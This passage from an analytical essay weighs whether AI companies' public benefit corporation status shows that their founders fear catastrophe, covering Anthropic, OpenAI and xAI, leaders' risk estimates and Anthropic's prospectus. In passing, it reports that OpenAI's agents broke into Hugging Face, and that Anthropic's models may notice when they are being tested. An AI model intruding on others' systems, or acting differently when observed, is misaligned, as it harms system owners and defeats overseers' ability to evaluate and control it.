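Good AI researchers are scarce and some of them worry about the technology, so a founder could plausibly adopt PBC status to help with hiring. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, structured her start-up Thinking Machines Lab as a PBC. According to eWeek, it had already attracted about 30 researchers and engineers when it was announced, many of them from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. But this is thin evidence for a recruiting motive, because they may have come for Murati, the pay or the research, and no one seems to have asked them whether the charter mattered.

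One possible motive is **reputation**, and the evidence for it comes mostly from sceptical journalists. Calcalist's *Can AI Public Benefit Corporations truly serve the public?* (2023) called the form "a nice branding idea" after the start-up Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion. When news of xAI's status came out, Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups ‘Benefiting Humanity’* treated it as the latest example of a fashion. Dorff and colleagues found that PBCs selling to consumers raised more money, which fits this motive but has other explanations. The motive fits xAI badly, because the company doesn't seem to have announced its status.

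**Defence against takeover** is a better-supported motive, at least at OpenAI. In a remark that Engadget repeats, a source inside the company called the form a "safe harbor" that would let OpenAI turn down a rival's bid. The *Drakes Landing* decision has since made the defence more credible. But Michael Dorff told Engadget that OpenAI's nonprofit probably wouldn't have had to sell to the highest bidder anyway, so the form may have added little. The motive is also less convincing for a young private company whose founders control the votes, because a hostile bidder can't buy control on the stock market.

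**Protection of directors.** Founders usually sit on their own boards, so they benefit personally from the safe harbour against lawsuits. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press article in La Nación, reports that shareholders generally dislike the form because it gives more power to the board than to them. A founder who wants freedom from investors could like it for that reason, whether she plans to use that freedom for safety or for a project they would never approve. Directors of ordinary corporations rarely lose such lawsuits either, so legal protection is probably a minor motive for most founders.

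Of the three companies, only OpenAI seems to have faced pressure from officials. Its talks with the two attorneys general explain why the nonprofit kept control, and some of the charter's terms, better than they explain why OpenAI chose to become a public benefit corporation, since that was already part of its December 2024 plan. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026) attributes the officials' scrutiny partly to OpenAI's size and visibility, and says smaller companies would probably attract less.

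Each of these motives makes founders who don't fear catastrophe more likely to adopt the form, and so lowers the likelihood ratio. A founder who does fear catastrophe may also have these motives. She may want to prevent a disaster, hire good people and keep her seat on the board, and her charter would look the same if she wanted only one of the three.

### How common is the form among AI companies?

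In the best available count, The Information found that only 4 of the 96 American generative AI start-ups in its database were nonprofits or benefit corporations. The article is undated, but it still describes xAI as having an unusual structure. Andrew Harper, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told the publication that such structures "create friction for investors" and that most start-ups don't want the extra complexity.

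A more complete count would be difficult. The Grunin Center at New York University's law school used public records to confirm close to 7,000 benefit corporations of all kinds in 13 jurisdictions, more than 3,000 of them in Colorado. The 13 did not include Delaware, which publishes no comprehensive list, although the center expects it to be one of the main states where companies adopt the form.

If about 4 percent of AI start-ups adopt the status, the rates in the worked example are far too high for them. Even if the founders of all four adopting companies feared catastrophe, an adoption rate of 80 percent would mean that at most five of the 96 companies had such founders. Either few of these founders fear catastrophe, or most who fear it run ordinary companies. Many of the 96 may sell products built on other companies' models, and their founders might see little reason to think about catastrophe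 when they choose a legal form.

When few companies adopt benefit status, adoption may be strong evidence of a founder's beliefs, because few founders can be choosing it for other reasons. But it is less informative among the companies that build the most powerful models. The Future of Life Institute (2026) compares the structures of eight developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese companies are ordinary for-profit businesses. The other three, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, all began as independent American start-ups and have all held benefit status, so we can't use it to tell their founders apart. Perhaps all the founders feared catastrophe, or perhaps later companies copied earlier ones, but three cases are too few to tell which.

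Some AI companies have adopted public benefit corporation status while saying little about catastrophe. According to *Thinking Machines*, a page by Lightspeed, one of the company's investors, Thinking Machines Lab's mission is to build a future in which everyone has the knowledge and tools to make AI serve their own needs. This public purpose concerns access to the technology, and a founder could hold it while thinking disaster very unlikely. Murati may well worry about disaster too, but her company's legal form doesn't show whether she does.

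### Three choices compared

Anthropic's founders chose public benefit corporation status in 2021, when it was rare among AI companies and no official was pressing them to adopt it. Their purpose clause was about developing AI responsibly, and their first investment documents already provided for a committee that would elect some of the directors. That provision is the strongest evidence from the founding of what they believed, because a founder who wanted only a good image or a secure board seat had no need to promise to give up some control.

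The reasons Anthropic gave when it announced the Trust in 2023 match all three beliefs. That statement is weaker evidence than the investment documents, because Anthropic was explaining itself to the public two years after adopting the status. The statement also describes catastrophe as possible without giving a probability.

xAI's choice in 2023 is harder to read. The form wasn't part of the original filing, the purpose would have suited a bakery, and the company is not known to have added any safeguards. According to The Decoder, it was planning to raise at least $1 billion by the time the status became public.

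xAI's silence about the status counts slightly in Musk's favour. An action that nobody was meant to see can be good evidence of belief, because it wasn't done to impress anyone. Spence points out that people who get an education needn't think of themselves as signalling. But xAI may have mentioned the status privately to investors or recruits, and a lawyer could have suggested it as a routine option.

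OpenAI's choice differs from Anthropic's and xAI's because the PBC form replaced a stricter structure. A PBC has slightly less freedom to pursue profit than an ordinary company, but OpenAI gained some freedom by adopting the form.

OpenAI's leaders said openly that they wanted capital. Engadget's *OpenAI's for-profit plan includes a public benefit corporation* quotes the company as saying that its December 2024 plan would let it raise money "with conventional terms like others in this space". OpenAI could have chosen PBC status in 2019, when it created its capped-profit company. Delaware's PBC law was nearly six years old by then, but OpenAI said that no existing structure that it knew of struck the right balance. Its 2019 decision to put investors beneath a nonprofit and limit their returns was better evidence of concern about AI than its adoption of PBC status in 2025.

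Altman did claim some sacrifice. In May 2025 he said that it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company", and that he was happy to do without investors who didn't care about the mission (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). The article names no investor he turned away and no sum he gave up, so the remark reveals little about his beliefs. He also probably couldn't have made OpenAI a fully normal company, because two attorneys general were reviewing the plan.

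The likelihood ratios in the next table are rough judgments. They apply to the hypothesis that a company's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. As before, the prior probability of this hypothesis is 30 percent.

| | Anthropic, 2021 | xAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the form replaced | Nothing; the company was new | An ordinary company a few weeks old | A capped-profit company that put its mission first |
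| Purpose | Written for an AI company | Copied from the statute | The nonprofit's existing mission |
| Safeguards beyond the statute | A planned committee to elect directors | None known | The nonprofit's control and a mission-only clause, after talks with officials |
| Best-supported rival motive | Freedom from investors | Imitation of rivals | Raising capital |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 to 4 | 1 to 1.5 | About 1 |
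| 30 percent becomes | 46 to 63 percent | 30 to 39 percent | About 30 percent |

Much of Anthropic's higher figure comes from the planned committee. PBC status alone might deserve a ratio of 1.5 or so.

Private papers can be better evidence of motive than a charter. Musk's lawsuit revealed handwritten diary entries by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who presumably didn't write them to impress investors. The Grunin Center describes the entries as appearing to hint at long-standing plans for a for-profit company.

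Expensive decisions can also be good evidence of founders' beliefs, though it is not always clear which beliefs. In February 2026 the US Department of War offered Anthropic and OpenAI contracts that gave the department wide discretion over how it used their models. Anthropic refused because it wanted protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed, with an additional limit on use. Both companies were PBCs, so their status did not help predict which would refuse. Refusing cost Anthropic far more than filing a charter, even if Claude then became the most downloaded AI app. But someone who thought an AI catastrophe almost impossible could have refused for the same reasons.

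## What does dropping or keeping the status reveal?

xAI's exit is at most slight evidence that Elon Musk had become less worried about an AI catastrophe, because ordinary business reasons explain it at least as well. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept the status, but Anthropic's founders gave up little by keeping it and OpenAI may not be free to drop it. Anthropic's warning to investors about existential risk looks like better evidence, since buyers can sue over a misleading prospectus. But the threat of a lawsuit mostly gives companies a reason to mention every danger, however unlikely they think it is.

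### Six reasons to leave

A founder might give up the status because he has become less afraid of catastrophe. He might also have decided that the status is useless, wanted to avoid the annual report it requires, hoped to please investors, let his lawyers simplify the paperwork, or believed that his own control of the company served the same purpose. Only the first reason would mean that his estimate of the danger had changed. The table shows what an observer would expect to see in each case and how well xAI's record fits.

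| Reason for leaving | Expected timing | Would he hide it? | Expected later conduct | Fit with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less fear of catastrophe | After a change of mind | Probably | Lower estimates of the danger, fewer calls for safeguards | Poor |
| The form is useless | Any time | No need to | Stronger safeguards, if he still fears catastrophe | Mixed |
| The annual report | Near a deadline | Probably | Little public reporting | Good |
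| Fundraising | Before a deal closes | From the public, not from investors | A large investment soon afterwards | Good |
| Legal tidying | Near a merger or a move to another state | No need to | Documents that give the right status | Poor |
| Personal control | Once his control is secure | No need to | Resistance to outside checks | Mixed |

The timing fits fundraising and the annual report best. xAI was raising money in the month it dropped the status, and if it used the calendar year, its first report had come due at most about ten days earlier. Both reasons could have played a part, though no investor has publicly described asking for the change. Legal tidying fits less well, because xAI's two mergers came ten and 21 months later. A careful tidy-up would probably also have included telling the lawyers who were still calling xAI a benefit corporation in court a year after the change.

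xAI's secrecy doesn't help much in telling the six possible reasons apart, because companies seldom publicise charter amendments and announcing the loss of a public purpose would have been awkward for xAI whatever its reason.

Musk's later statements count against the idea that his fear had faded. *马斯克最新访谈*, 赵's Chinese account of Musk's July 2026 interview with The Economist, says the interviewer asked whether he still put the chance that killer robots would end humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and he didn't deny it. He also wanted leading AI companies to inspect one another's models. In September he backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down AI development. But his fear could have fallen in 2024 and risen again, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so his 2026 statements are only weak evidence of what he believed when xAI dropped the status.

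The evidence on personal control is mixed. Musk has kept firm control of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and a founder who can't be outvoted has little use for a law that protects directors from investors. Yet he doesn't seem to expect anyone to control the technology. TRT Haber's *Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi* reports that he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that even supposedly rich people wouldn't control AI and that it would control itself. These positions are compatible, since he could be sure of his control over the company and still doubt that he could control the AI it builds.

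If Musk thought public benefit corporation status was useless but still feared catastrophe, he might have replaced it with something stronger, such as Anthropic's Trust. xAI isn't known to have done so, but that may be because he thought no legal structure was worth the trouble.

### What the exit is worth in numbers

Bayes' rule applies to dropping the status as well as adopting it. Suppose that 10 percent of founders who fear catastrophe would drop the status within a few years of adopting it, compared with 20 percent of other founders. The likelihood ratio is then 10/20, or 0.5. An observer who is 30 percent confident that a founder fears catastrophe starts with odds of about 0.43. If the founder drops the status within that time, the odds halve to about 0.21, a probability of about 18 percent.

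That fall from 30 to 18 percent depends on how many of the fearful founders think the form is useful. Suppose those who think it useful never drop it, and those who think it worthless drop it 20 percent of the time, like everyone else. Since fearful founders drop it 10 percent of the time overall, half of them must think it worthless. The next table shows what happens when that share is higher.

| Fearful founders who think the form worthless (assumed) | Fearful founders who drop it | Other founders who drop it (assumed) | Likelihood ratio | 30 percent becomes |
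|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 18% |
| 75% | 15% | 20% | 0.75 | 24% |
| 90% | 18% | 20% | 0.9 | 28% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 1 | 30% |

If everyone thinks public benefit corporation status is worthless, dropping it reveals nothing about a company's fears. A homeowner who cancels her fire insurance after finding that it excludes most fires may be as worried about fire as before.

Musk probably belongs near the bottom of the table. xAI copied its purpose from the statute and isn't known to have added any safeguards, so there is little sign that he ever relied on the form. A ratio between 0.8 and 1 seems reasonable for the exit, which would lower the observer's estimate from 30 percent to no less than 26 percent. Multiplying this by the earlier ratio for xAI's adoption of the status, between 1 and 1.5, gives a range of 0.8 to 1.5. Someone who watched xAI both take the status and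 drop it should therefore end up between 26 and 39 percent, not far from the original 30.

### What the leaders say about the odds

Musk gives the clearest recent figure for the risk from AI. On 23 September 2026 he told 央视财经 (2026), the finance channel of China's state broadcaster, that there was a 90 percent chance of a prosperous future with AI and a 10 percent risk that AI would replace people. He didn't say whether he meant extinction or something milder. Earlier that month, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz recalled Musk telling him there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI destroying humanity.

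Amodei no longer likes to put a number on the chance that AI could kill all humans. When CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him for one, he replied that there was some chance of things going wrong but that it was "not all that high", according to the transcript in The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*. He said he used to talk about a single probability because it was an easy way to express the point. In *P(doom)*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) cites a range of 10 to 25 percent for him from Wikipedia, but that figure is second-hand and refers to "something bad happening", which may not mean extinction.

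Sam Altman told Fortune that he didn't know how anyone could estimate whether the chance of extinction was 10 percent, according to CNA's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk 'unacceptable'* (2026). He added that "whether it's 10 or eight or six", companies had to avoid taking that risk.

| Leader | Company's benefit status | Latest dated statement on the odds | Other figure |
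|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | Dropped by May 2024 | 23 September 2026: 10 percent risk that AI replaces people | 10 to 20 percent that AI destroys humanity, as Cruz recalled it |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Kept since 2021 | 12 September 2026: "not all that high", with no number | 10 to 25 percent that something bad happens, second-hand and undated |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Kept since October 2025 | 12 September 2026: doesn't know how to estimate it, but 10 percent would be unacceptable | None |

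The companies' status has no obvious connection to these statements. If leaders dropped the status because they weren't worried, Musk should sound the least worried of the three, but he doesn't. The statements are hard to compare, though, because the three men were talking about different events, and Altman was asked about the end of this decade while Musk gave no date.

Even a perfect match between the leaders' estimates and their companies' status would prove little. If the two were unrelated, the leader whose company dropped the status would still have a one-in-three chance of having the lowest estimate. Colleagues at the same company can also disagree. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. An outsider can't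 learn from Anthropic's charter whether its leaders agree with him.

The statements are doubtful evidence of belief. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, questioned "whether people believe what they say" in The Irish Times (*If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, 2026), and said that for some the warnings may partly be marketing. She also thinks nobody knows enough to make such predictions. She compares one group of nine forecasters, who gave a 30.5 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200, with a study of 89 superforecasters and other experts, who gave a 0.38 percent chance of AI causing extinction by the end of this century. The questions differ, but not by enough to explain most of that gap, so an executive could sincerely hold almost any figure in between.

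A leader who sincerely fears AI might also drop the status. The Economist's interviewer asked Musk whether he would board a rocket with a 10 to 20 percent chance of exploding and killing him. He said he would, explaining that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to, so all anyone could do was reduce the chance of a bad result. A founder's safety reason for taking a precaution depends on how much he thinks it would reduce the danger. A founder who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent with or without a benefit charter has no safety reason to keep the charter, while a much less frightened founder who thinks it would cut the chance from 5 percent to 4 percent does.

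Amodei told Cooper, in a related point, that a flat 10 percent sounds like a roll of the dice. He said the chance of disaster would be very low if the industry took the right paths and could exceed 10 percent if it took the wrong ones. On that view, a leader's overall estimate depends partly on what he expects rivals and governments to do, and his own company's charter has little effect on them.

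### Is keeping it more revealing?

In the worked example, 90 percent of the founders who fear catastrophe keep the status, and so do 80 percent of the rest. The likelihood ratio for keeping it is 1.125, which raises the observer's estimate that a founder fears catastrophe from 30 percent to about 33 percent. Most founders keep the status whatever they believe, so keeping it is weak evidence of a founder's beliefs.

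Anthropic's listing was a harder test than an ordinary year, because its new investors might have preferred a company that put them first. They don't seem to have minded the status. According to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, Anthropic had expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each but sold them for $83. They began trading the next day at $111.50, about 34 percent higher. Nobody can observe what the same investors would have paid for shares in Anthropic as an ordinary company. If they would have paid 1 percent more, keeping the status cost about $800 million of the $81.3 billion raised. The founders might have accepted that cost just to avoid bad publicity about dropping the status before a share sale.

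Founder control also made the status easier to keep, because public investors who dislike the company's purpose can't outvote the founders. Even a founder who didn't care about catastrophe could have kept the status, because it gives directors more legal protection and doesn't threaten his control.

The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) expects the pressure to deliver profits to test Anthropic's commitment from now on. Keeping the status would reveal more if, for example, the share price halved and several of the largest investors offered badly needed money on condition that Anthropic became an ordinary company. If the founders refused, they would be giving up that money to keep the status, a sacrifice they didn't have to make in November 2026.

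OpenAI can't give up its public purpose without the Foundation's approval, so it would keep its public benefit corporation status whether or not Altman wanted it to. Keeping the status is therefore hardly evidence of what he believes.

His decision not to list OpenAI's shares in 2026 is slightly more informative. He told Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety. The delay could be expensive, since investors who have already bought Anthropic shares may want fewer of OpenAI's. But OpenAI had other reasons to wait. The New York Times reported in June that the company was already considering a delay, and CNA notes that SpaceX's shares were falling sharply at the time.

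### A warning under threat of lawsuits

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The Los Angeles Times quotes a more guarded sentence, in which advanced AI could pose such risks to society "if not developed and deployed responsibly."

This seems more serious than an interview, because American securities law lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the prospectus contains a false statement or leaves out something important. They generally don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Few companies, if any, have suggested to investors that their product could lead to human extinction, according to Hindustan Times's summary of a Reuters report. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that this was "not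 an ordinary technology risk".

The law penalises leaving out a risk much more than exaggerating one. Investors could have sued Anthropic for enormous sums if it had omitted a danger that later came true, but nobody loses money by relying on a warning about a danger that never does. Leaders who put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent would approve the sentence, and leaders who put it at 0.1 percent probably would too, on their lawyers' advice. Anthropic had even less choice than most companies, because an investor could have quoted Amodei's many public warnings about the danger in court.

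Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. Even so, Anthropic's list is long, taking up about 80 of the 261 main pages in the draft that Reuters saw, compared with 38 of 277 in SpaceX's prospectus. But most of SpaceX's business isn't AI, and a long list may reflect legal caution more than the founders' fears.

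Some of the more specific admissions are better evidence, because they could put off customers as well as investors. Anthropic wrote that its models may notice when they are being tested, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety." It also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These passages are defensive too, but a company would be less likely to think of including them if nobody there had studied the problem closely. They are evidence that Anthropic's staff take the danger seriously, but not that its leaders think a disaster is probable.

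Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, writes on thezvi that in the prospectus Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot", mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most problems of controlling AI as prosaic. If he is right, the founders are more worried than the prospectus suggests. Both readings can be partly true, because lawyers want every danger listed, while the people selling the shares want the worst ones to sound remote. The word "could" suits both groups because it is compatible with almost any probability above zero.

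A promise in the other direction deserves similar skepticism. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" and wouldn't bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The prospectus is probably the better guide, because a buyer of the shares could more easily sue over a promise in it that Anthropic didn't intend to keep.

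### Conduct that would reveal more

Amodei's essay of 12 September may have risked more for Anthropic than the prospectus did, because the company was about to ask investors for money. The Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in value on 14 and 15 September, as traders worried that slower AI development would mean less spending on chips. Shares then recovered, partly because he and Altman stressed that pacing wouldn't mean investing less. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors, and that they could help the largest companies shut out smaller rivals.

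A company would reveal more by holding back its best model for a year while a rival sold a similar one, because leaders who thought catastrophe very unlikely would have little reason to give up that revenue. It could also use more of its scarce computing power for safety, which took about 6 percent of what Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. Or it could give outsiders a veto. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit independent evaluators with the access of an employee, and by November OpenAI had what Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". Access lets evaluators find and report a problem, but the company gives up little unless they also have a binding right to stop a release. Musk has proposed that companies let rivals try a model before its release. If he agreed not to release Grok until a rival had approved it, he would give a competitor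 power over his revenue, which xAI never did as a benefit corporation.
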